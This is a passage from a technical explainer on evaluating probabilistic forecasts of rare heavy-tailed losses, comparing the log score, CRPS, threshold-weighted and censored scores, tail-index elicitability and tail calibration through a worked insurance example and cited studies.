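which is never larger in size than 2|R(x) − F(x)|, whatever the loss y turns out to be. Adding up over all thresholds, the CRPS gap can never exceed 2∫|R(x) − F(x)| dx. For losses, this is at most twice the sum of the two forecasts' means, so it is finite whenever the means are. The lighter forecast's annual mean is $0.3 million below the true one, and its chance of exceeding any given loss is never higher. The limit in this case is therefore twice $0.3 million, or $0.6 million.

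The log-score gap grows without limit as the loss x increases. For the lighter forecast, the gap is −0.693 + 1.5 ln(x/10), so every tenfold increase in the loss adds 3.45.

| Size of the loss | Lighter forecast's extra log score | Lighter forecast's extra CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.76 | $0.35 million |
| $1 billion | 6.21 | $0.52 million |
| $10 billion | 9.67 | $0.57 million |
| $100 billion | 13.12 | $0.59 million |

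The CRPS grows with the loss, but by almost the same amount for both forecasters. After a $1 billion loss, both have a CRPS of about $999 million. The forecaster with the lighter tail understated the chance of a loss that large by a factor of a thousand, but their CRPS is only half a million dollars higher.

### Locality

The log score is local, meaning it depends only on the probability or density that the forecast gave to what happened. If two forecasters gave the same density to a loss of $100 million and that loss occurs, they get the same log score, even if one expected most large losses to be near $80 million and the other near $15 million. The CRPS would favour the forecaster whose probability lay closer to the outcome. José Bernardo proved in 1979 that, with more than two possible outcomes, the log score is essentially the only proper rule that is local in this strict sense. *Minimum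 scoring rule inference* (2014) describes a weaker form of locality that admits other rules, which also use the slope of the density at the outcome.

People who favour locality argue that a forecaster should be scored only on the probability given to what occurred, but Buchweitz and colleagues note that scores derived from real decisions are often not local. Some organisers use both kinds of score. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes a contest to forecast deaths in armed conflict that uses the CRPS to measure the distance between forecast and outcome, and complements it with the log score, which measures the probability given to the outcome.

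Locality has one clear advantage for rare losses. Because the log score is local, the firm's three forecasters tie on it in a quiet year, while the CRPS favours the lighter forecast because it also depends on the probabilities they gave to losses that did not happen. The disadvantage is that the log score requires a density, and many forecasts come as a set of simulated outcomes. The CRPS is easy to compute from these, but the log score requires a further assumption to turn them into a density.

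### Large firms and small firms

Because the CRPS is measured in money, the penalty for an error grows with the scale of the losses. For example, a second firm might have losses that follow the same pattern at a hundredth of the size, so that its large losses start at $100,000. Ann uses the heavier tail for the large firm and the true tail for the small one. Bob's forecast for the large firm is exactly right, but he uses the lighter tail for the small one.

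| | Ann's expected cost per year | Bob's expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | $95 | $5 |
| Log score | 0.0003 | 0.0061 |

Bob's relative error is much larger than Ann's, and the log score penalizes him about 20 times as much. Under the CRPS, he scores much better than she does because his error concerns a small firm.

Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, call a rule locally scale invariant if a small error, measured relative to the spread of the outcome, costs the same at every scale. The log score has this property and the CRPS doesn't. They propose a scaled CRPS that does. With lower values better, it is

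E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|,

where y is the outcome and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term divides the forecast's average distance from the outcome by the forecast's own spread. The second term stops forecasters from improving their scores by exaggerating that spread.

Bolin and Wallin tested the three scores on 500 simulated series of 600 values each, with volatility that changed over time as it does in financial markets. They counted how often each score ranked the correct model above models with the wrong spread. The scaled CRPS and the log score did almost equally well, and the ordinary CRPS did considerably worse because its average depended too much on the volatile periods.

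Whether scale should count depends on who uses the forecasts. An insurer that pays claims in dollars has good reason to care more about the large firm. In a similar example from Bolin and Wallin, a scale-invariant score for disease forecasts would give too much weight to people in small counties. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin, 2023) describes a case where scale should not count. Engineers design drains and bridges for local rainfall, so accurate forecasts of extreme rain matter as much in dry regions as in wet ones.

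Scale invariance has a drawback when tails are heavy. The lighter forecast for the firm has about half the spread of the true one, so each extra million dollars of loss adds about 0.85 more to its scaled CRPS than to the true forecast's. With scaling, the gap between the two scores therefore grows in proportion to the loss. When γ is 2/3, the variance of this gap is infinite, so the expected lead never reaches twice its standard deviation, however many years are scored. The log-score gap grows only with the logarithm of the loss and has a finite variance.

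### Should the penalty have a limit?

The forecast's tail determines how fast the log score grows as the outcome becomes more extreme. Bolin and Wallin show that the score of a normal forecast grows with the square of the outcome. Suppose someone forecast the size of the firm's large losses as normal, with the correct mean of $30 million and a standard deviation of $10 million. After a $100 million loss, that forecast's log score would be about 20 worse than the true forecast's. After a $1 billion loss, it would be about 4,700 worse, and no plausible record of good forecasts could make up for that.

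If a forecast gives the outcome a density of zero, the log score is infinite, and so is the forecaster's average from then on. *A Probabilistic WxChallenge Proposal* (2025), a plan for a weather-forecasting contest, treats this as a practical obstacle to averaging scores. Reinhard Selten objected to the infinite penalty in 1998 because forecasters may have to invent very small probabilities to avoid it. A density of 10⁻³⁰ scores 69 and a density of 10⁻³⁰⁰ scores 691, yet no evidence could show which estimate was better. Contest organisers often limit the penalty by setting a minimum probability.

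Less extreme surprises can also distort a ranking. Bolin and Wallin give an example with two models and two outcomes. The first model was much more precise about the first outcome, and both models missed the second by more than five of their own standard deviations. The second model won on the average log score, by 6.38 to 6.42, because its forecast of the second outcome was slightly wider. The second model also won on the CRPS, so a slower-growing penalty is not always enough to prevent this distortion.

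The main argument for an unlimited penalty, made by Riccardo Benedetti in 2010, is that it gives forecasters a reason to consider every possible event, however unlikely. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that adding log scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities a forecaster gave to everything that happened. A single probability of zero makes the whole product zero, because the forecaster has declared the actual record impossible. A gambler who divided all their money among the possible outcomes in proportion to the forecast would likewise lose everything if an outcome with zero forecast probability occurred. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the log score may be the better choice for earthquake alarms, where false confidence can lead to deaths, and they would consider the Brier score where overconfidence does less harm.

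The threat of an infinite score may not change much for the firm, because a forecaster who declares losses above $500 million impossible will be wrong about once in 18,000 years. Until then, the forecaster can score slightly better by moving the probability of those losses to smaller ones.

Bolin and Wallin instead limit the penalty with a robust CRPS, which counts any distance beyond a chosen limit as equal to that limit. This makes the average score less sensitive to faulty measurements and freak values. But it suits rare losses poorly, because with a limit of $100 million, a $1 billion loss would have almost the same effect on the ranking as a $200 million loss.

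## Can scoring be aimed at large losses without rewarding alarm?

The log score and the CRPS assess the whole forecast, including its predictions for modest losses, so someone who cares only about losses above $100 million may prefer to wait for one and then check who predicted it. People often judge forecasters this way after a financial crash or a flood, and it favours those who always predict disaster.

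### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose a fourth forecaster, an alarmist, has the firm's true γ but puts the yearly chance of a loss above $10 million at 50% instead of 2%. The alarmist's density is then 25 times the true one at every loss above $10 million, so after any such loss the alarmist's log score is better than the true forecast's by ln 25, or 3.22. In a year without such a loss it is worse by 0.67, and averaged over all years it is worse by 0.60. An examiner who grades only the years with such losses ranks the alarmist first.

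Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, named the problem and demonstrated it with a simulation. The set-up matched Gneiting and colleagues' calibration simulation, except that the current state had a variance of 1/3 and the outcome varied around it with a variance of 2/3. A "perfect" forecaster knew the state, an "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run pattern, and an "extremist" knew the state but added 2.5 to every forecast.

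| Average score | Perfect | Unconditional | Extremist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, all outcomes | 0.67 | 0.99 | 6.96 |
| Squared error, largest 5% of outcomes | 2.12 | 4.30 | 1.61 |
| Log score, all outcomes | 1.22 | 1.42 | 5.90 |
| Log score, largest 5% of outcomes | 2.30 | 3.03 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the largest outcomes. Two thirds of the variance in this simulation is unpredictable noise, and an outcome is usually extreme because the noise pushed it up. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's point forecast averages 0.67 and the extremist's averages 3.17, so the extremist is slightly closer. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, which rare losses seldom are.

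Lerch and colleagues also cite a 2010 study of the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasts, in which Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found that people who did well on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. But forecasters who don't raise the alarm risk being punished if disaster follows. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists to prison for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, and they were cleared only in 2015.

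Choosing cases by the forecast instead of the outcome can also let developers manipulate the comparison. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two rainfall systems only on heavy rain. If the agency grades the hours when either system forecasts at least 20 mm, the second system's developers can have it forecast exactly 20 mm whenever they expect that to score better than the first system's forecast. If only the first system's forecasts decide which hours count, its developers can keep them all below 20 mm and avoid any further comparison.

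### Why a weight on the outcome breaks propriety

A softer approach is to grade every year but multiply each score by a weight w(y) that is larger for larger losses. Suppose the forecaster believes the density is g and reports f. Under the log score, the expected weighted score is

−∫ w(y) g(y) ln f(y) dy.

Apart from a constant factor, this is the ordinary expected log score for an outcome whose density is proportional to w(y)g(y). Because the log score is strictly proper, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting that altered density instead of g. Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan proved in 2011 that multiplying any proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper, and Lerch and colleagues also give this general result.

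Grading forecasts only in years with a loss above $100 million ranks forecasters the same way as giving each year's score a weight of 1 if the loss is above that amount and 0 if it is below. Forecasters then get their best expected score by reporting what they believe about losses given that the loss is above $100 million. Someone who thinks the chance of such a loss is 0.06% would do best to report 100%.

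Gentler weights can also reward alarm. If an insurer weighted each year's score by the dollars lost, the best-scoring report for this firm would say that a loss above $10 million was certain and give that loss a tail index of 2, which implies an infinite mean.

More data does not help, because the heavier forecast's density exceeds the true one at every loss above $21 million, so it gets the better log score after every loss above $100 million. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008), in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, showed this by simulating 10,000 series of 2,000 values each from a normal distribution. They scored the true distribution and a heavier-tailed one with the weighted log score, grading only values below −2.5. The heavier-tailed distribution scored better in almost all of the series.

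### Three repairs

The repairs score every year, including those without a large loss. In the threshold-weighted CRPS, the weight depends on the cutoff x instead of the outcome y:

twCRPS = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

The Brier score at each cutoff is proper, so a weighted sum of these scores is proper too. A weight of 1 for cutoffs above $100 million and 0 for those below limits the sum to the higher cutoffs. According to *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025), this is the most widely used score of its kind.

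Diks and colleagues repaired the log score by splitting each observation into two stages. The first stage reveals whether the loss exceeds the threshold r, and the second reveals its size. If p is the forecast probability of exceeding r and f is the forecast density, their two scores are:

Conditional likelihood score = −ln(f(y)/p) if y > r, and 0 otherwise

Censored likelihood score = −ln f(y) if y > r, and −ln(1 − p) otherwise

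The conditional score measures only how well a forecast predicts the size of losses above the threshold r. It divides the forecast by p, the forecast probability of exceeding r, so a forecaster gains nothing by inflating p. The censored score adds the log score for whether the loss exceeds r, and is unaffected only by how the forecast spreads its probability below r.

The next table scores the firm's forecasts with r at $100 million.

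| Outcome and score | Lighter (γ = 1/3) | True (γ = 2/3) | Heavier (γ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss below $100 million: twCRPS | $0.01 | $20 | $84 |
| Loss below $100 million: conditional | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss below $100 million: censored | 0.00002 | 0.00063 | 0.00113 |
| $200 million: twCRPS | $100.00 million | $99.93 million | $99.86 million |
| $200 million: conditional | 6.28 | 5.93 | 5.94 |
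| $200 million: censored | 17.10 | 13.30 | 12.73 |

The heavier forecast still has the best censored score after a $200 million loss, but its score is now worse than the true forecast's in all the other years. The expected score penalties per year, compared with reporting the true forecast, are as follows.

| Score | Lighter | Heavier | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all cutoffs | $514 | $95 | $3.5 million |
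| twCRPS above $100 million | $19 | $23 | $11,520 |
| Log score | 0.0061 | 0.0003 | 0.60 |
| Conditional likelihood above $100 million | 0.00019 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| Censored likelihood above $100 million | 0.0018 | 0.00014 | 0.013 |

None of these scores rewards the alarmist, but the conditional score doesn't penalize the alarmist either, because it depends only on how large the losses above $100 million are and ignores how often they occur. An insurer needs to know both, so the censored score, which accounts for both, is usually the better choice. Diks and colleagues also found in simulations that it was better at detecting the wrong distribution.

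The threshold-weighted CRPS has a different weakness. Like the Brier score, it penalizes forecasters only lightly for denying a rare risk. The lighter forecast understates the chance of a loss above $100 million by a factor of 32. The ordinary CRPS penalizes it more than five times as much as the heavier forecast, but the weighted version penalizes it slightly less than the heavier one. Even a forecast that declared such losses impossible would receive a penalty of only $20 a year, which is also less than the heavier forecast's.

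### Weighted scores for point forecasts

Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious fix for point forecasts, but Taggart found one by splitting the squared error into two parts at the threshold. Each part is a consistent score for the mean, and the upper part is zero when the forecast and the outcome are both below the threshold.

The choice between grading only the extremes and using a weighted score affects how AI weather models compare with traditional ones. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with the European weather centre's physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to win when they graded only the records that occurred, but the AI models generally did better under weighted scores.

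The AI models forecast extremes too rarely, so most of their errors were misses, while the physics-based model raised more false alarms. Grading only observed extremes ignores false alarms. The upper part of the squared error penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss when the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the threshold, on opposite sides. Biegert and colleagues warn that this asymmetry may encourage less extreme forecasts. A consistent score can therefore still penalize imperfect forecasters more if they err towards alarm.

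### The case for the plain log score

Weighted scores discard information, which can make it harder to tell which forecast is right. Lerch and colleagues base this objection on the Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933. The lemma applies when one of two fully specified distributions generated the data. Among all tests that wrongly reject the first distribution at a given rate, a test based on the ratio of the probabilities that the two distributions gave to the data is the most likely to reject the first when the second is true. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between the distributions' total log scores. In this setting, therefore, no weighted score can give a more powerful test than the log score, even if the user cares only about the tail.

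For the firm's forecasts, the table shows how many firm-years it takes for the true forecast's expected lead to reach twice the lead's standard deviation.

| | Against the lighter forecast | Against the heavier forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 2,300 | 22,900 |
| Censored score above $100 million | 12,300 | 45,300 |

Losses between $10 million and $100 million are about 30 times as common as larger ones. Both depend on the same γ, so the smaller losses are evidence about the larger ones, but the censored score discards most of that evidence.

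Lerch and colleagues then designed a test that should have favoured weighted scores. They used three distributions that differed only above zero. One had a normal upper tail, one had a heavy upper tail, and the third was an equal mixture of the two. Each simulated sample had 100 observations.

When the data came from the normal distribution, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored score favored the mixture over the heavy-tailed forecast more reliably as the threshold rose. When the data came from the heavy-tailed distribution, the mixture should have beaten the normal forecast, but the weighted scores showed this less often as the threshold rose, and the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored score increasingly favored the normal forecast.

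This happens because few or no observations exceed a high threshold. If none does, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored score depend only on the forecast probabilities above the threshold, and the forecaster with the lightest tail scores best on both. For our firm, there is a 53% chance of no loss above $100 million in 1,000 firm-years. The plain log score would usually draw on about 20 losses above $10 million in the same sample.

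Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, reply that this argument addresses the wrong question. A user who cares about only one region wants to ignore errors elsewhere, and the plain log score can't do that. Suppose a forecaster states twice the true chance of a loss between $10 million and $100 million but gives the correct probabilities for all larger losses. The log score penalizes this forecaster about 20 times as much as the heavier forecast, which nearly doubles the chance of a loss above $100 million. The censored score does not penalize the first forecaster at all.

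Holzmann and Klar proved that the censored score gives the most powerful test among weighted scores that depend only on the forecast within the region of interest. They also compared two models of daily returns on Deutsche Bank shares from 2009 to 2016, one of which allowed for asymmetry between gains and losses. Neither the log score nor the CRPS showed a significant difference between the models, but the censored score significantly favoured the asymmetric model for the larger losses. Most of the weighted scores leaned towards the other model for gains.

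The two sides make different assumptions about how small losses relate to large ones. If one formula governs both, small losses are the best evidence about large ones, and the plain log score uses them. If large losses have different causes, a good record on small ones may be misleading. Deciding between these assumptions requires data on large losses, which are scarce.

Weighting changed little when Lerch and colleagues compared four models' quarterly forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The best overall was a single-series model whose volatility could change over time. For inflation in the current quarter, its CRPS was 0.143, compared with 0.167 for a version with fixed volatility. But when they graded only the most extreme 10% or so of quarters, the fixed-volatility version scored better for both growth and inflation. All four models also seemed better at forecasting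 inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which is hard to believe.

The threshold-weighted CRPS largely restored the original ranking, with 0.018 for the changing-volatility model and 0.026 for the fixed-volatility model. But the statistical evidence for the differences was generally weaker than under the ordinary CRPS. Weighting corrected the error caused by scoring only the extreme outcomes, but it added little to what the ordinary score had already shown.

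### Training models for the tail

Forecasters can also use weighted scores to fit a model. In practice no model is exactly right, so the score used in training determines which errors remain.

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tested this on wind speeds at 124 British weather stations, counting speeds above 12.5 metres per second (about the top 2.5% of observations) as extreme. They trained three kinds of model on the CRPS, then retrained them in two ways. The first added the threshold-weighted CRPS to the ordinary CRPS, because the threshold-weighted score alone would leave the forecast below the threshold undetermined. The second added a penalty for poor tail calibration, which means forecasting the wrong frequency or the wrong distribution of extreme speeds. The table compares the retrained models with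 the originals on later data.

| Model | Added in training | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | twCRPS | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.09% worse |
| Linear | Tail penalty | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.77% worse |
| Neural network | twCRPS | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.11% worse |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.12% worse |
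| Generative model | twCRPS | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.15% worse |
| Generative model | Tail penalty | 57% lower | 42% higher | 0.98% worse |

Adding the threshold-weighted CRPS roughly halved tail miscalibration with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The tail penalty was less reliable and did more harm to overall performance. The linear model's overall miscalibration rose by 187%, but from a low level, so in absolute terms its tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration worsened.

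Wessel and colleagues also trained the neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 versions had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some were reasonably well calibrated for extreme winds and others were poorly calibrated. The ordinary scores could not be used to tell which were which. Both kinds of retraining reduced the variation in calibration for extreme winds.

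Other studies disagree about whether emphasizing extremes makes forecasts of ordinary outcomes worse. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (Hakvoort, François and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong trade-off in linear models of Dutch wind speeds. Forecasts of extreme winds improved but forecasts of ordinary winds got worse, even with tuned weights. *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts* (Zischke, Martin and colleagues, 2022) reports no such trade-off when combining models of US stock returns. In a volatile period, fitting the combination to the tails with the censored score improved the forecasts on every accuracy measure used.

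All this work concerns extremes that are fairly common. Wessel and colleagues wanted to study higher wind speeds but did not have enough data. Their extremes made up about one observation in 40, whereas the firm loses more than $100 million about once in 1,600 years.

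## Can any score tell a heavy tail from a light one?

With enough losses, a strictly proper score can distinguish the firm's three forecasts, because they differ for every loss above $10 million. It is harder to detect a forecast that matches the truth for nearly every loss anyone will ever observe but has the wrong tail index. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that, for any proper score, some forecasts of this kind have almost the same expected score as the truth.

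### A mixture takes the heavier tail

Suppose a forecaster thinks the lighter tail (γ = 1/3) is almost certainly right but allows a 0.1% chance that the heavier one (γ = 0.8) is. If a loss exceeds $10 million, this forecaster's probability that it also exceeds x million is

0.999 × (10/x)³ + 0.001 × (10/x)^1.25.

The heavier tail's contribution is negligible at smaller losses, but it falls more slowly as losses grow. It overtakes the lighter tail's contribution at about $520 million, and at much larger losses it makes up almost the whole probability. The tail index describes what happens as losses grow without limit, so the index of this mixture is 0.8, the same as if the forecaster had been certain of the heavier tail. Giving the heavier tail any share above zero produces the same index.

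Brehmer and Strokorb call a summary a max-functional if its value for a mixture of two distributions is always the larger of their two values. The tail index and the largest possible loss are both examples. Expected shortfall fails Osband's condition, but the tail index meets it, because if two distributions have the same index, so does every mixture of them. We therefore can't use the condition to determine whether the tail index is elicitable.

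Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose some score made the true index the uniquely best report, and consider mixtures of two distributions with tail indices 1/3 and 0.8. When the heavier tail's share is 0, reporting 1/3 has the better expected score, and when its share is 1, reporting 0.8 does. The expected score under a mixture is a weighted average, so the gap between the two reports changes linearly with the share and must be zero somewhere in between. But the true index of the mixture at that point is 0.8, so reporting 0.8 should have a better expected score than reporting 1/3, not an equal one.

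A forecaster can make expected shortfall elicitable by reporting value at risk alongside it. Brehmer and Strokorb show that no finite list of companion summaries can do the same for the tail index, provided that each summary is elicitable and changes continuously as distributions mix.

### How little a tail error can cost

Asking for the whole distribution doesn't solve the problem either, and for the log score the proof is short. Let f be the true density and h the density of a much heavier tail. A forecaster reports the mixture r = (1 − ε)f + εh. Since h is never negative, r(y) is at least (1 − ε)f(y) at every outcome y, and therefore

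−ln r(y) ≤ −ln f(y) − ln(1 − ε).

For any outcome, the mixture's log score is worse than the true forecast's by at most −ln(1 − ε). This limit is about 0.001 when ε is 0.1%, and it approaches zero as ε does.

The next table shows what an ε of 0.1% can do to the firm's forecast when the heavier tail has an index of 2.

| | True forecast | True forecast with 0.1% of the γ = 2 tail |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss above $100 million | 0.0632% | 0.0638% |
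| Above $1 billion | 0.0020% | 0.0022% |
| Above $10 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00013% |
| Above $100 billion | 0.000002% | 0.000022% |
| Mean loss per year | $0.6 million | infinite |

The expected log-score penalty for this mixture is about 0.00002 per loss, far below the limit of 0.001. The true forecast's expected lead would reach twice its standard deviation only after roughly 260,000 losses. A thousand firms like this one would take about 13,000 years to have that many losses between them.

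Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem covers every proper rule, including the weighted ones, as long as the expected scores are finite. The penalty for the mixture is at most ε/(1 − ε) times the penalty for reporting the true forecast in a world where the heavier tail was right. It therefore shrinks to nothing as ε does. Under the CRPS it shrinks even faster, in proportion to ε². Reporting the heavier forecast (γ = 0.8) instead of the true one costs $95 a year, so mixing in 0.1% of it costs about a hundredth of a cent, and the mixture still has an index of 0.8. (The γ = 2 mixture is a case the theorem leaves out for the CRPS, because a forecast with a tail that heavy always gets an infinite CRPS.)

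Combining several scoring rules to catch what each one misses doesn't help in any useful way, as Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. Suppose a collection of rules scored every forecast with too heavy a tail at least some fixed amount worse than the true distribution. If the true distribution had a heavier tail than the forecast, the penalties across the collection would have no upper limit. The collection could at best show whether a tail was exactly right, and couldn't usefully rank forecasts that were all somewhat wrong.

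### What can still be compared

The theorem is about forecasts constructed to go undetected by a given score, and it doesn't rule out telling two particular forecasts apart. About 43 losses are enough to distinguish the lighter-tailed forecast from the true one. The chance of a loss above a fixed threshold, such as $100 million, is an ordinary probability that a proper score can elicit. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that people often want the tail index only to estimate a high quantile or an expected shortfall, which are easier to elicit.

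Whether that is enough depends on what the forecast is for. An error in the tail that no score can detect hardly matters if the liability is capped, but it can matter more than everything else in the forecast if there is no cap. The firm's 99.9% quantile is about $74 million with or without the 0.1% mixture. For an insurer covering losses between $50 million and $100 million, the mixture adds about $300 to an expected payout of $52,000 a year. But if the insurer offers cover without a limit, the expected payout under the mixture is infinite and no premium is high enough. Expected shortfall is infinite too, so it is only a partial solution.

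### Scoring only the largest losses

A method in Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, avoids the impossibility result by changing what the score is applied to. It has three steps:

- Sort the losses and take the k largest.
- Divide each of them by the next largest loss, the one ranked k + 1.
- Score the resulting ratios against a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a ratio exceeds z is z^(−1/γ).

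The last step relies on a standard result about heavy tails. When losses above a threshold are divided by that threshold, their distribution approaches a Pareto distribution as the threshold rises, and the only parameter of that Pareto distribution is the tail index.

The density of the Pareto distribution is (1/γ) × z^(−1/γ − 1), so a single ratio has the log score

ln γ + (1 + 1/γ) ln z.

Let H be the average of ln z over the k ratios. The average log score is ln γ + (1 + 1/γ)H. Its slope in γ is (γ − H)/γ², which is negative below H and positive above it, so the score is lowest, and so best, at γ = H. H is the Hill estimator, a classical estimate of the tail index.

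For example, suppose the five largest losses in a record are $60 million, $30 million, $20 million, $18 million and $15 million. With k = 4, the ratios to the fifth-largest loss are 4, 2, 1.33 and 1.2, and the average of their logarithms, which is the estimate of the index, is 0.64. The average log score is 1.45 for an index of 1/3, 1.19 for 2/3 and 1.21 for 0.8. If the largest loss had been $600 million, the estimate would have been 1.21, which implies an infinite mean, so one loss can change the conclusion when there are so few.

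The theorem doesn't apply to the method because each candidate is a single Pareto distribution, and a mixture of two Pareto distributions with different indices isn't one. Restricting the candidates this way assumes that the distribution of losses settles into a power law at high values and that the k largest losses are in that range. If the true distribution were the mixture with an infinite mean, the ratios would indicate an index near 2/3 until the threshold approached $10 billion, which only about one in 16,000 of the firm's large losses would exceed.

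Bladt and Øhlenschlæger stress that weighting a score above a fixed threshold doesn't have the same effect, because the region above it may not reflect the limiting tail. Their method uses one of the observed losses as the threshold, which rises as the record gets longer.

When a ratio z is very large, the CRPS grows in proportion to z, while the log score grows only in proportion to ln z. The average CRPS therefore converges to its expected value only if the ratios have a finite mean, which requires a tail index below 1. The usual error bars, based on a normal approximation, also require a finite variance, which means an index below 1/2. The logarithm of a Pareto ratio has a finite mean and variance whatever the index, so neither condition applies to the log score.

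For the firm, whose tail index is 2/3, the average CRPS converges, but the usual error bars don't apply because they require a finite variance. Nobody can check such conditions beforehand, because they depend on the index, which is unknown in practice. However, they matter only for each forecast's own average. The difference between two forecasters' CRPS is bounded when both forecasts have finite means, so a direct comparison doesn't require a finite variance.

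### How much data it takes

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger tested the log score on losses simulated from the Fréchet and Burr families of distributions, which both have power-law tails. The true index was 1, and the candidates were 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5. They drew 100 samples for each family and sample size, and varied k from 50 to a quarter of the sample.

| Losses in each sample | Fréchet | Burr |
|---|---|---|
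| 1,000 | No reliable choice of the right index | No reliable choice |
| 100,000 | Right almost every time, for every k tested | Right consistently only for small k, deep in the tail |

Samples of 10,000 fell between these two. The Burr distribution is harder because its losses don't resemble a Pareto distribution until further into the tail. The results were much the same when the size of the losses varied by a factor of up to two within a sample. But these are samples of losses rather than years, and a thousand firms like the one in the example would take 5,000 years to have 100,000 losses above $10 million.

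A larger k makes the Hill estimate steadier but also brings in losses that don't belong to the tail. In another of their simulations, with 10,000 Fréchet losses and a true index of 0.66, the estimate was too high by 0.006 on average when it used the largest 5% of losses and by 0.048 when it used the largest 25%. Its standard deviation from sample to sample fell from 0.030 to 0.015.

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger then applied the method to 1,340 US claims for bodily injury in car accidents, which the Insurance Research Council collected in 2002. They compared indices of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 1.3, averaging the log score over values of k from 10 to 335. Indices of 0.8 and 1 tied for best with almost identical scores, followed by 1.3, 0.5 and 0.3. The confidence intervals for the difference between the top two mostly included zero.

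That tie matters for pricing because the mean of claims above any high threshold is five times the threshold with an index of 0.8, but infinite with an index of 1. More than a thousand claims were therefore not enough to show whether the mean claim is finite.

Splitting the claims by the claimant's sex left the ranking about the same. But among claims with no lawyer involved, 0.5 scored best and even 0.3 was competitive. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger suggest that smaller claims may be less likely to involve a lawyer. The pattern also fits the rule that a portfolio mixing lighter-tailed and heavier-tailed claims has the heavier tail.

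### Tail calibration

Instead of averaging a score, an examiner can check directly whether the forecast probabilities of large outcomes match what happens. Allen and colleagues define tail calibration by two conditions. Let F be the forecast, Y the outcome and t a high threshold. The occurrence ratio compares how often outcomes exceed t with how often the forecasts, on average, said they would:

P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)].

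For each outcome y above t, the forecast also gives a position between 0 and 1:

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

The position of an outcome y above a threshold t is the forecast probability that an outcome above t would be no larger than y. A forecast is tail calibrated if, as t rises towards the largest possible outcome, the occurrence ratio tends to 1 and the positions become evenly spread between 0 and 1. With real data, the examiner estimates the occurrence ratio by dividing the number of outcomes above t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t, and then plots the positions.

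The table shows the results of both checks for four forecasts for the firm. The last row gives the share of losses above $100 million whose position is above 0.9, which should be 10%.

| | Lighter (γ = 1/3) | Heavier (γ = 0.8) | Alarmist | True with 0.1% of the γ = 2 tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence ratio at $100 million | 32 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| At $1 billion | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
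| At $10 billion | 32,000 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Share of positions above 0.9 | 32% | 6% | 10% | 10% |

The alarmist predicts the sizes of large losses perfectly but fails the test of tail calibration, because such losses happen far less often than forecast. The mixture almost passes at $100 million, but its occurrence ratio keeps falling towards zero as the threshold rises, so it isn't tail calibrated either. A score gives little weight to an error that rarely matters, but the occurrence ratio doesn't shrink an error because losses above the threshold are rare. Tail calibration therefore distinguishes forecasts that have nearly the same expected score. To notice the error in the mixture, however, an examiner would need losses above $10 billion, and this firm has one about every 1.6 million years.

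Ordinary calibration checks can also miss errors in the tail. In one of Allen and colleagues' examples, the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The forecaster tosses a coin and reports a uniform distribution either from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 2. The errors cancel, so the forecasts pass the usual check. But they give an average probability of 30% to outcomes above 0.9, which occur only 10% of the time.

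The positions matter most when forecasts vary from case to case. Allen and colleagues imagine a forecaster who knows how widely risk varies but not which cases are risky, and so assigns high and low risks at random. The average forecast probability is right at every threshold, so the occurrence ratio is always 1. But the largest outcomes come mostly from the riskiest cases, to which the forecaster has usually assigned an ordinary risk. Those outcomes are much larger than their forecasts implied, so their positions bunch near 1.

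Tail calibration, like ordinary calibration, doesn't reward a forecaster for knowing more. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest grouping cases by information available beforehand and repeating the checks within each group. A forecast that passes within more detailed groups makes better use of that information.

### Tail calibration on rain and heat

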